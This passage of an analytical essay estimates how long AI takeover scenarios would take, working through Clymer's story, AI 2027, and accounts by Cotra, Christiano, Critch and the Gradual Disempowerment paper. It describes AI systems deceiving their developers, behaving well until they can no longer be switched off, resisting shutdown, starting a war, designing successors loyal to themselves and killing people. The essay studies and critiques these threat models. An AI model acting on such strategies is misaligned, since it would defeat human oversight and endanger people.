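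The point of no return may come before the attack. Clymer writes of early 2026 that "humanity has already lost", before the war and before the weapon exists. His own account suggests that this may be slightly too early. The system estimates that its developer would need nearly six months of human labour to remove it from the company's computers. The company could do this but probably wouldn't, because its closest rivals are only four months behind. Removal becomes less feasible over the following months as copies start running in other countries. The system expects to win an open war against the world's militaries but still prefers not to risk one, so it must see some chance of losing as late as July. A fair range for the execution time is therefore a few months to ten months.

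The five-year figure runs to about 2031. Until then, the system depends on human helpers, whom it keeps under constant watch. One reader commented under the story that the surviving 3% could not keep the necessary industry running, and that the AI would soon stop working. Clymer gives the system hidden bases stocked with chips, batteries and machinery, but he describes the longest stage of the story, from 2027 to 2031, in the least detail, with only a few sentences.

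#### What holds the system up

Clymer writes that many of the experiments for the weapon "require days to complete" and calls these delays the system's biggest bottleneck. The system runs thousands of tests in parallel and replaces others with simulations, but its research is still slower than its thinking.

The size of the assumed saving is easy to miss. Clymer notes that in 2024 researchers thought the underlying technology was at least ten years away, and his system needs four months. Suppose that ten years was right and that nothing changed except the speed of thought. The formula for calendar time then shows how much of the decade can have been outside delay:

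(120 − delay) / 100 + delay = 4 months, so delay ≈ 2.8 months

At 1,000 times human speed, the answer is 3.9 months. In either case, roughly 97% of ten years of laboratory science would have to be thinking. The actual requirement is less extreme because the system also has far more workers than the few hundred people in related fields in 2024, and because simulation removes some tests. Still, the first assumption to check in the four-month estimate is how much testing simulation can replace.

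The laboratory may not set the date of the attack, though. Work on the weapon and work on starting the war both begin in March and run side by side. Taking the turn as the start of the month, the weapon needs four months. The war takes about four and a half months to break out, and the fighting needs another half month to exhaust both sides. The attack waits for whichever finishes later:

max(4, 4.5 + 0.5) = 5 months

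The weapon then sits unused for about four weeks, so faster experiments alone would not bring the attack forward unless the system timed the war around the weapon. Clymer does not say whether it did.

He is clearer about why the system chooses violence. It would prefer a gentler route, but it believes it cannot wait for heads of state to put it in charge of their armies, or for chief executives to build their companies around it. People take too long to understand their situation, write memos and pass them through a bureaucracy, while its AI rivals become stronger and more numerous every day. Without rivals, the system would have had much less reason to prefer a war to a slow handover.

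Human decisions slow this plan too, although it was designed to avoid waiting for people. American intelligence officers take several weeks to become convinced that China is about to invade Taiwan, the president thinks the matter over, and Congress votes. On the dates that fit together best, the slowest part of the plan consists largely of waiting for these decisions.

### The technology behind the shortest estimates

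Estimates of days or weeks assume capabilities that Clymer's system does not have. The best-known early figure comes from Yudkowsky (2008), who imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than people and takes about a week to go from solving one scientific problem to having working molecular-scale machinery. At that speed, a week is equivalent to about 19,000 years of human thinking. The AI spends almost none of the week thinking and much of it waiting for other people's laboratories and deliveries. Yudkowsky added that a cleverer planner might well find a faster way.

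In the 2025 book, the corresponding stage also takes about a week, though the AI follows a different route. Both weeks cover only part of a takeover. The 2008 week starts when the AI can already solve the problem, and Sable's week starts three years into the story, when Sable has just become superintelligent.

Machinery of this kind would remove most physical delays. Very small machines work quickly. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the book's website, describes a protein that walks along fibres inside cells at up to 200 steps a second. If the machines also copy themselves, nobody has to build a factory, and if they can use common elements from the air, as in Sable's case, they don't have to wait for a supply chain.

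Self-copying has the largest effect. Sable's machines double in number perhaps once an hour, so ten doublings, an increase of about a thousandfold, would take ten hours. Algae, which can double in less than a day, would need up to ten days, and an industry that doubled every year would need ten years. Clymer's system thinks up to 1,000 times faster than people but has to rebuild with excavators, concrete and production lines, and it takes until 2031. The gap between a week and four years in these two stories comes almost entirely from different assumptions about what the systems can build with, and has little to do with their intelligence.

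Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such machines are possible because living cells already contain them. Algae are solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, will make almost any protein from the right instructions. This is a reasonable argument that the laws of physics allow the technology, but it doesn't establish how long the technology would take to invent and mature, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as "a separate question". They answer that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than people and that physical tests would probably not hinder it much.

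The fastest scenarios depend mostly on that last claim. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* concedes that even a very intelligent civilisation must sometimes wait for results, but predicts that better thinking will replace many tests and speed up others. Critics expect the laboratory work to take years whoever does it, with many intermediate tools to build along the way. If the critics are right, the one-week stage takes several years, and the fastest scenarios end up slower than Clymer's.

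### Does an unspecified route have a duration?

Accounts of fast takeover tend to say that nobody could know exactly how a superintelligence would do all this. The coda to the book's story compares humanity to a person playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The person cannot predict the program's moves, but "That you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call", as SuperSummary quotes it. In *Why did you pick this setup?* Yudkowsky and Soares add that an outcome can be predicted without knowing the path to it when almost all paths lead there. They would have liked to write ten or a hundred stories but had room for only one.

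*AGI Ruin* makes the argument more generally. Yudkowsky writes that a powerful AI considers options people would never think of, and that people could foresee everything a plan would do only if the AI that made it were weaker than they are in that field. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. The person could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on laws of nature that nobody had discovered yet.

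It would be unfair to demand a complete plan, because a human writer can't be expected to work out a superintelligence's best strategy. Refuting one detail of Sable's escape rules out only one of many possible paths.

But the argument supports a claim about who wins, not about how long it takes. A beginner playing Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing whether the game will last 20 moves or 60. The beginner could estimate the length from thousands of earlier games, but there are no earlier takeovers, so a takeover's length has to be estimated from its stages. If the route is unspecified, there are no stages, and nobody can find the critical path, ask which parts depend on deliveries or experiments, or notice that two dates conflict. Any careful reader can find a two-month mistake in Clymer's story, but could not check the timing of a scenario in which the system only "develops overpowering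 technology". This makes such a scenario less useful as an estimate, however likely its ending.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (listed among the responses in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*). For durations, the charge of unfalsifiability applies more to people who take a number from the book's stories than to Yudkowsky and Soares, who present only the ending as a prediction and say that the timing is uncertain. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they also call the technologies in their last chapter speculative, and defend only the broader claim that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics.

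Clymer ran into the problem once the system in his scenario controlled its developer's computers. He could finish the plot only by appealing to unlimited intelligence, which he calls a "superintelligence of the gaps", and that did not satisfy him. So he wrote out a specific route, warning that his guesses were probably wildly wrong. He asked readers who might object that the experiments would take too long to remember the difference between a blogger on a Sunday afternoon and a nation of machines.

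There is something to this reply. A more capable planner could always use a plan that a person had thought of, so every route that would really work sets an upper limit:

shortest possible takeover ≤ length of any route that works

If Clymer's route is sound, a system like his could take over in ten months or less. But sceptics dispute whether the weapon could be ready in four months, and if the route fails, it sets no upper limit on how long the shortest takeover would take. Even if the route works, a system might choose a slower takeover that was safer for it, as Clymer's does when it delays its attack until a war has weakened its opponents.

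An estimate should probably treat the disputed technology separately from everything else. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that self-copying molecular machinery would work as described, so that the final stage takes a week, and an 80% chance that the system would have to rebuild ordinary industry over four years. The average is about 3.2 years, which is wrong in both cases. Reporting both durations with their probabilities avoids this error and lets a reader who disagrees about the technology change the 20% without redoing the rest.

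## Takeover through institutions run by AI

The system in Clymer's story starts a war because it cannot wait for presidents and chief executives to put it in charge, but in another group of scenarios they do. A company or ministry gives an AI system some authority because it does the work well and cheaply, then gives it more because the results are good. If the system's goals later turn out to differ from those of the people who appointed it, they may no longer be able to dismiss it.

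The system mainly has to stay trusted until people can no longer take this authority back, so its best strategy is to do good work and wait. A treacherous system is therefore hard to tell from a loyal one, since both would behave well for as long as people could still switch them off.

Human decisions set the pace. Before an organisation extends a system's authority, someone has to see how the system has done so far, agree to the change and rearrange other people's work around it. Take an invented government that hands over four departments in turn, each after a six-month trial and two months of deliberation:

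4 × (6 + 2) = 32 months

Competition between people can shorten this scenario more than faster thinking can. If the trials depended on outside events, such as a harvest or a tax year, even an infinitely fast system would need the full 32 months. But if a rival state's progress frightened the government into handing over all four departments at once, the total would fall to eight months.

Some trials are also much shorter than others. A manager can tell within a day whether a program runs, but it might take decades to find out whether a pension reform was wise. Delegation should therefore happen fastest in work where success is quickly apparent. In *AI 2027*, AI systems begin by writing code and gain influence over company strategy only after building a good record on short-term decisions.

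AI systems get harder to check as people delegate more to them. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that AI systems may have seen far more data about their field than any person has, that they think very quickly, and that there are very many of them. People now often have to understand a system quite well to put it to work, but he expects that AI may take over this job too.

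### Three months to the point of no return

*AI 2027* gives the most complete set of dates for this route. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and wrote two endings, which diverge at a single vote. People lose control in the "race" ending and keep it in the other. The story's leading AI company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional.

The count below starts in September 2027 with Agent-4, the first OpenBrain system that deliberately works against the company. Its predecessor, Agent-3, had also failed to adopt the goals OpenBrain wrote for it, but it was not plotting anything.

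| Stage in the race ending | Date | Months since September 2027 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research and works against the company | September 2027 | 0 | Earlier systems that automated coding and research |
| A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | October 2027 | 1 | Fear of losing the lead to DeepCent |
| Agent-5, a successor loyal to Agent-4, starts work inside OpenBrain | November 2027 | 2 | The vote and Agent-4's research |
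| Senior officials come to rely on Agent-5; last month in which people could plausibly keep control | December 2027 | 3 | Trust in Agent-5 |
| Agent-5 goes on public release | Mid-2028 | About 9 | Evidence that it refuses malicious requests |
| The American and Chinese systems give way to a joint successor, Consensus-1 | 2029 | 16 to 27 | An arms build-up, then a treaty |
| Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | Mid-2030 | About 33 | An economy that no longer needs people |

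The scenario dates its early events only to the month, so "about three months" could be two to four. If the count ends at the killing instead, the duration is 33 months.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers gather several signs that Agent-4 is working against them, though each has an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 until it knows more. In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the press, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government joins the company's leaders on an oversight committee. DeepCent is only two months behind, and the committee decides that it can't risk stopping, in a vote that two members could have reversed by changing sides.

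The company's dependence on AI makes the choice harder. *AI 2027* gives a multiplier, m, for how much faster algorithms improve with AI than with people alone. Removing the AI would cut the rate of progress by 1 − 1/m. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so OpenBrain would lose a third of its pace. By June 2027 it is 10 and the loss would be 90%, and by September it is 50 and the loss would be 98%. The safety team proposes a smaller step that would keep Agent-3 running, but by then any retreat looks likely to slow progress substantially.

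While people argue, Agent-4 works on its successor. Like Sable in the story by Yudkowsky and Soares, it has to work out how to make a more capable system keep the goals of the one that built it. Sable needs three years for this and Agent-4 about two months. This is partly because the two stories make different guesses about how hard the problem is. But Sable also has to do its research in hiding, while designing the next system is the job OpenBrain has given Agent-4. Agent-4 can therefore put 300,000 copies to work on the company's own computers, each thinking at 60 times human speed.

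Agent-5 cannot start work until Agent-4 has finished the design and the committee has allowed the project to continue. The design takes about two months and the vote comes after about one. Agent-5 then needs roughly another month to win over the government:

max(2, 1) + 1 = 3 months

Kokotajlo and his co-authors think AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in their story. If this changes only the design stage, that stage takes between 12 days and 10 months. If the human decisions take as long as before, the total is 2 to 11 months. Making AI research five times faster saves only one month, because the committee and the officials become the slowest part.

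These three months are hard to divide into waiting time and execution time, because no single act was clearly the first irreversible move. The obvious candidate is Agent-5's arrival in November, which would mean two months of waiting and one of execution, but people could probably still have shut Agent-5 down in December. If so, they lost control because they did not use it while they had it. The safest figure to take from the scenario is the full three months.

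The December 2027 date is a judgement, and *AI 2027* says only that it was "probably" the last month in which people had a plausible chance. If a determined government could still have recovered in mid-2028, the point of no return would come six months later. It is hard to dispute that the point has passed by late 2029, when everyone in the story knows that the AI systems would win any fight. A cautious estimate would therefore put it between December 2027 and late 2029.

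The starting point is also debatable. OpenBrain begins taking strategic advice from Agent-3 around June 2027, before any of its systems has a motive for takeover. Counting from then gives six months instead of three, and counting from early 2026, when AI first speeds up the company's research noticeably, gives nearly two years. These longer figures include the passive part, in which people come to depend on AI in ways that Agent-4 later exploits.

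### Why Agent-5 does not attempt a coup

In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly seize power openly, but people would still have a good chance of switching it off. It waits instead, because that chance is shrinking even without a coup, and so gains the same power at much less risk. Officials talk to it for hours a day and soon cannot imagine working without it. Those who warned of disaster lose their audience as the months pass and nothing goes wrong.

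Agent-5 needs less skill at persuasion for this than one might expect, because the most powerful people in the story already want to beat China and are inclined to believe that the system is safe. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. But the plot does require the government to change its habits very fast. In late 2026, bureaucracy and purchasing rules slow the US Department of Defense's adoption of OpenBrain's systems. In 2028, its commanders agree to take people out of the loop after Agent-5 persuades them that China is building terrifying new weapons. A reader who doubts that a military could change so much in two years has good reason to lengthen this part of the timeline.

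By mid-2028, "a century has passed within the Agent-5 collective" in six months. As a speed-up, this is:

100 years / 0.5 years = 200

The century must refer to how fast each copy thinks, not to the combined work of all the copies. Agent-5 starts with 400,000 copies, which would do 200,000 years of work in six months even at human speed. In September 2027, a year passes every week inside the company's AI workforce, a speed-up of only about 52 times.

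These rates show that the later stages depend little on thinking. Between September and December 2027, a copy running at 50 times human speed has more than 12 years to think. From December 2027 to mid-2030, a copy running at 200 times human speed would have 500 years. No plan needs that much thought before its next step, and an arms race, a treaty, and the construction of robots and factories take up the thirty months.

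Consensus-1 also takes some of that time by choice. It can improve its odds by gathering more power first, so it waits longer than a person in its position would. Even after its factories have filled the industrial zones, it spends about three months building around people before it attacks them. A system in more of a hurry might therefore have acted before the thirty months were up, at greater risk to itself.

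### Would people still be defenceless in 2030?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the killing in mid-2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an essay on his website, he objects that the scenario has the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's stay roughly the same. The scenario has cancer and even ageing cured by 2029, and he argues that people with medicine that good should be much better protected against a biological attack.

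He thinks even technology that is now under development would help a great deal. His rough guess is that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, that telling people at once when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimates that the measures together would cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20, enough to stop even measles from spreading. This estimate multiplies the effects of the individual measures, which assumes that none makes another less useful. He concedes that the measures would not stop the small armed drones that are also part of the scenario. Imperfect defences might still be enough, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose and might be deterred by a high chance that its attack would partly fail.

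He makes a similar argument about computer security. If machines thinking at 2,400 times human speed cannot write code without critical flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

This depends on three conditions, which Buterin himself lists. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants any defences. In the race ending, at least two of these conditions fail well before 2030. By then Consensus-1 has no rival and has captured governments and the media. A city that wanted air filters and sensors would have to order them from an economy run by Consensus-1, which could supply bad ones or none.

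His argument is stronger against the stages of late 2027, when independent systems still exist. He wants people to have their own loyal AI tools that can warn them when another system is manipulating them. Equipping everybody would take a long time, but he thinks equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the key decisions is more realistic. If the officials in the story had such tools, Agent-5 might need much longer than a month to win their trust, or might fail. But the tools would have to be in use before the three months began. He expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027, which would leave more time to prepare the tools.

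Defences that took effect only after the point of no return would help less. A system that held back from killing people might leave them alive for decades but still make every important decision, which would already be a takeover. Such restraint would delay or prevent the killing, but would not change when people lost control.

### What starts the final loss of control

Other accounts of this route give far fewer dates and disagree about what ends the period of apparent good behaviour. In Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), it ends when the AI systems judge that an uprising would probably succeed. In Christiano's account, an outside crisis ends it. Andrew Critch describes a takeover with no moment at which apparent good behaviour ends.

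| Account | What starts the final loss of control | Stated durations | Does any system plan it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Officials' growing reliance on Agent-5 | About 3 months to the point of no return, about 30 more to the killing | Yes |
| Cotra | The systems' odds of success become good enough | None for the takeover | Yes |
| Christiano | A war, natural disaster or cyberattack | None | Not necessarily |
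| Critch | No single event | "Within a few years" for replacing most workers in the companies concerned | No |

#### Good enough odds

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains one very capable model, Alex, to do scientific research. Her story has two main stages. In the first, in the laboratory, people reward Alex for work that looks good to them, and it learns that telling them what they want to hear sometimes gets more reward than honesty. It behaves well in every test because good behaviour is rewarded. In the second, Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research and development.

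Fairly soon, Magma's staff can no longer follow the research. Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that has happened since. The staff still reward the copies, but can judge their work only by crude signs such as whether profits are rising. Meanwhile, an uprising becomes more likely to succeed. Once the copies expect more reward from an attempt than from continued obedience, they try to seize control of whatever decides their rewards. Cotra expects much the same if Alex ends up with some other goal, since most goals are easier to pursue without human control.

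Cotra gives no length for either stage. The closest she comes is in a footnote, where she estimates that the technology for a galaxy-wide civilisation would arrive two to five years after mass deployment, rather than ten or more. This technology forecast would set an upper limit on the length of the takeover only if the takeover came first, and she does not say that it must. She does suggest that there may be little warning, because by the time people have indisputable evidence, an attempt may be only months away or may already have happened.

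A failed attempt would not necessarily make people much safer. Cotra assumes that Magma would respond by penalising the behaviour it had caught, and she expects this to teach Alex to avoid anything that people could discover and punish later. Alex would become more patient, and the next warning would be harder to see. Shutting Alex down would be safer, but a competitor might then deploy something similar. After a failed attempt, the takeover could therefore take longer overall, with a shorter period in which people could notice it.

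The story deliberately assumes that Magma races ahead and takes only the most obvious precautions. It also moves faster than Cotra thinks likely. She expects companies to train and deploy such models gradually over many years, with no clear line between laboratory and deployment. An estimate based on her expectations would need a much longer first stage, and she gives no figure for its length either.

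#### A crisis from outside

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world with many AI systems in many institutions. Some of them seek influence for its own sake, and at first they get it by being useful and harmless, for instance by earning money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails publicly, as when an automated company steals its customers' money or a law-enforcement system resists being shut down. People deal with each case, but the better they are at stopping small failures, the less likely they are to see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more.

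In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. If a collapse came, the systems would then do better by grabbing what they could than by continuing to serve institutions that might not survive. Christiano expects the collapse to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop doing their jobs, which makes the crisis worse and causes more systems to fail. He thinks this differs from an ordinary disaster because people are left facing capable influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of.

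Christiano gives no duration for any of this. He mentions "several years" once, to say that even that much time would not reassure him. The length depends heavily on when a large enough shock arrives, and that is better expressed as a probability than as a date. Suppose that such shocks come at random, once in ten years on average. Once society has become too dependent to recover, the average wait is ten years, but the chance of a shock within three years is already:

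1 − e^(−3/10) ≈ 26%

An AI could not make an earthquake come sooner by thinking faster. But an AI that could start a war, as the one in Clymer's scenario does, would not have to wait for a war to break out.

The wait also makes the point of no return harder to date. Until the shock comes, people could in principle reduce their dependence on automation, though Christiano thinks this would take an explicit, large-scale and perhaps very expensive effort. Whether they pass the point of no return before the shock depends on whether they would actually make that effort. A forecaster could reasonably date it to the start or the end of the wait, which in the example above are ten years apart on average.

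Christiano also describes a version without any visible catastrophe. Military leaders give an order and the automated army ignores it. The leaders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same kind of machinery. To them the loss of control seems to take a few hours, but it happened at some unknown earlier time. Nobody could measure how long it went unnoticed, because nobody had tested the army with an order it would refuse.

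#### No event at all

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies run by AI displace people, although none of the AI systems plans to. At first, software helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software proves able to do most of the managers' work, and companies that do not adopt it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and other industries begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, they have replaced almost all their human workers, who receive generous pensions.

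That is the only duration Critch gives for the story. In later stages, company boards can no longer tell whether their firms serve people or merely keep them content, and courts find no fault because goods are cheap and plentiful. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to close. Much later, the companies use up resources that people need to live but machines do not.

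Critch wrote several versions to show that the details hardly matter. In one, software replaces managers first and engineers later. In another, the order is reversed. This affects how delays add up. When two stages both have to finish, the slower one sets the pace, but when either of two developments could start the process, the earlier one does. If management software were three years away and engineering software five, the web would begin to form after:

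min(3, 5) = 3 years

In Critch's story, banning management software for a decade would delay the start of the process by only two years, because engineering software would start it instead. Critch compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler soon rejoins them. In the story, competitive pressure keeps the process on course, so slowing it would require easing that pressure, not just correcting one company.

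In his third version, governments play a more active part and demand detailed reports from the automated companies and their banks. Countries with looser rules then boom, and stricter ones either relax their rules or lose importance. When some people call for a shutdown, their governments find that it would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The point of no return therefore comes when no government is willing to do what a shutdown would require, even though one is still physically possible.

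Competition explains only part of this takeover, however. The companies in Critch's story act against people because training has given their AI systems goals that nobody can read and that only roughly match what the owners want. If developers could reliably give the systems the right goals, companies could be just as efficient and might automate just as fast without a takeover, since they would have no reason to destroy their shareholders' drinking water. The "few years" in the story is the time companies take to automate, which is only part of the time it takes to lose control.

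### Measuring delegation

The extent of delegation is hard to measure even within one organisation. A hypothetical AI company might report that AI leads 40% of its research, up from 5% a year earlier. If "leads" means that AI plays the main role under human supervision, the figure does not show that 40% of the research happens without human oversight.

The staff of such a company would know the technology unusually well. Much of AI research also gives quick feedback, which makes it one of the easiest kinds of work to hand over. The rise would therefore be weak evidence of how fast a ministry or an army would delegate, and the race ending of *AI 2027* requires both to move almost as quickly as OpenBrain. The 40% also wouldn't measure how hard it would be to take the work back. Knowing how much the company's research would slow down without the AI would be more useful for judging how close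 a point of no return might be.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's pace against real events. The grade covers only the period that had already passed, in which the scenario describes better AI and growing reliance on it. It does not test the takeover stages, which begin in September 2027.

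## Gradual loss of control over years or decades

Nobody plans the takeover in Critch's story of automated companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors apply a similar idea to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose control even if AI improves only in small steps and no system seeks power. Theirs is one of the most detailed accounts of a gradual scenario, but they don't estimate how long any part of it would take, and the only dates they give are quoted from other writers, including Critch. Anyone who needs a duration has to use someone else's estimate or extrapolate a trend, and it helps to know what would take the time.

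### How people would lose influence

Kulveit and his co-authors give two reasons why governments, markets and cultures provide much of what people want. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs staff, so neither can neglect people's welfare forever. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even dictators have had to keep their populations alive and able to work and fight.

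AI then begins to do people's work better or more cheaply. An institution that needs fewer people has less reason to serve them. For instance, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. People's deliberate control over institutions also weakens. AI may also be better than people at following incentives that were already harmful, such as those to sell addictive products.

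Losses of control over the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Suppose voters demand a law to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits lobbying against it and trying to change public opinion. If they succeed, they automate further and have more to spend next time. Meanwhile AI produces more of what people read and watch, and the state gains new ways to influence what they believe, so organising against the change becomes harder. Eventually people can no longer influence what happens, and may be unable to secure what they need to survive.

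The claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need their labour is hard to test, because no society has ever managed without human workers. One piece of evidence against it is that retired people in many democracies live fairly well on public money, which suggests that votes can protect people who don't work. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, offered a possible answer in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that democracy spread because states with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies. If he is right, the votes that protect pensioners also depend indirectly on the need for workers.

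The scenario does not require misaligned AI or a mistake in training. The systems may be following their owners' instructions, such as to maximise a company's profits. Mowshowitz expects owners to let such systems act on their own, because those who insist on approving every decision will lose to competitors who don't. Eventually, the systems are pursuing goals that most people don't share and that even the owners can no longer change, which counts as a takeover.

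### Missed targets and accumulated damage

In the gradual half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano starts from the problem that machine learning is good at reaching targets people can measure, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. A police force can train a system to reduce reported crime, for example, but some ways of doing that make people safer and others only make them report less. At first the target and the real aim improve together, but as the systems become more powerful, they push the measured number far past the point where it still tracks the aim.

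People notice some of these failures and choose better targets, which help for a while. Eventually, Christiano suggests, millions of systems pursuing the old targets together resist any large attempt at repair. He gives no duration, and he thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to the idea that this is likely enough to worry about, without claiming that any is decisive.

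Better ways of measuring what people want would slow Christiano's scenario and might prevent it. They would help less in the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where the main problem is that institutions no longer have a reason to act on what people want.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event causes catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms build up. In her main accumulative scenario, which Jedlička (2026) summarises in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI contributes to manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights. None of these would destroy a society alone, but together they weaken it until a chain of failures causes an irreversible collapse.

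An accumulative scenario therefore needs two durations, one for the weakening and one for the collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares this with the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. Trading algorithms reacting to one another helped to erase almost $1 trillion from the US stock market within minutes, after a shift to automated trading that had taken years. The crash shows that a slow build-up can end suddenly. However, prices recovered in less than half an hour, so the comparison lacks the scenario's most important feature, that people would be unable to recover afterwards.

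The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require a collapse. The economy could grow and public services could improve throughout, while fewer and fewer of the decisions behind them depended on anyone's consent. There would then be no collapse that could be used to date the loss of control.

### A long process without a long plan

In a gradual loss of control, the number of steps in an AI system's plan can be zero. Chin describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and the product of many systems interacting, whereas he treats sudden loss of control as the work of a single system following a fairly direct path. In the gradual case, people take most of the actions that matter, such as replacing a department or canceling an approval process, each for local reasons.

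Take an invented economy in which organisations still make all their own decisions. Each year, one in five of those that have not yet done so hands its decisions to AI. After ten years, the share that has handed them over is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

A single plan that needed ten steps to succeed, each with a one-in-five chance, would work about once in ten million attempts. But if each organisation in an economy had a one-in-five chance of handing over control each year, most would have done so within a decade. No particular organisation has to act in a particular year, and one that refuses delays only its own handover. So multiplying probabilities, which can make a long plot look hopeless, is little help in judging how likely a gradual loss of control is.

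None of the systems in this example has to plan ten years ahead either. The process takes ten years because of how often organisations review their contracts, how much they trust the technology, and what their competitors are doing.

### What the published timescales measure

Most people who have put numbers on gradual loss of control expect it to take less time than the decades that "gradual" suggests. Mowshowitz points out that the word only distinguishes the scenario from a sudden takeover, and that it may still mean a few years. The figures below measure different things.

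| Source | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Any stage | None |
| Christiano, gradual half | Any stage | None |
| Critch | Automated companies replace almost all their workers | "Within a few years" |
| Benjamin Todd | The disempowerment process | 5 to 10 years |
| David Dalrymple | From early 2025 to irrecoverable loss of control | 1 to 5 years |
| David Dalrymple | From early 2025 to human extinction | 10 to 20 years |
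| Duvenaud | A comfortable period before resources become scarce | Perhaps "a long period" |

Dalrymple, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks economic competition or psychological dependence on AI could cause people to lose control irreversibly within 1 to 5 years. He thinks extinction would take longer, 10 to 20 years, partly because robotics is difficult. If both ranges are right, extinction would come 5 to 19 years after the loss of control.

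His figures are forecasts of dates, counted from the day he wrote, so they include any time before the process starts and can't be added to a start date. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, which publishes research on careers and global problems, was estimating how long the disempowerment itself might take, so that figure can be added to a start date. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner than Todd's figure suggests.

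Mowshowitz considers it possible that the point has already passed. He suggests that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download, there may have been no way out that people were plausibly willing to take. As in Critch's story, the date depends on whether one counts only what people are willing to do or everything they are able to do, and the two dates could be many years apart.

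If a gradual loss of control takes decades, the most likely reason is the comfortable period Duvenaud describes. He imagines people living in luxury apartments while a machine economy grows around them, perhaps to hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. Serious trouble starts when people have to compete with machines for something scarce, such as land or energy. He doesn't say how many years this would take, but the growth he describes allows a rough estimate. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which would take about ten years if the economy doubled every year and more than 230 years at 3% annual growth.

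He expects people to lose political power faster than this. Most of the comfortable period may therefore come after it is too late to change course.

### Extrapolating from business adoption

It is tempting to estimate the pace from data on how many businesses use AI. The US Census Bureau asks firms about this regularly. Between November 2025 and July 2026 the share using AI rose from about 18% to about 22%, according to figures reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and by the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). Four points in eight months is six points a year. If the line stayed straight, the time until every firm used AI would be:

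(100 − 22) / 6 = 13 years

That would be the middle of 2039, but rounding alone makes this date uncertain. If the published percentages are rounded to the nearest whole number, the real rise could have been three to five points, which gives a range of 10 to 17 years.

The shape of the curve matters as much. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only reluctant adopters remain. Adoption could also grow at a constant percentage rate for a time, though that growth would have to stop before reaching 100%. All three curves in this table pass through the same two data points.

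| Assumed growth after July 2026 | Half of firms use AI | 90% of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.7 years | 11.3 years |
| S-curve | 3.4 years | 9.2 years |
| Constant percentage | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |

Adoption could speed up if AI came built into software that firms already buy, or if firms feared falling behind competitors that had succeeded with it. It could level off well below 100%, because some small businesses may never have much use for AI. It could also fall after a serious accident or a new law. Two measurements eight months apart are not enough to tell which of these will happen.

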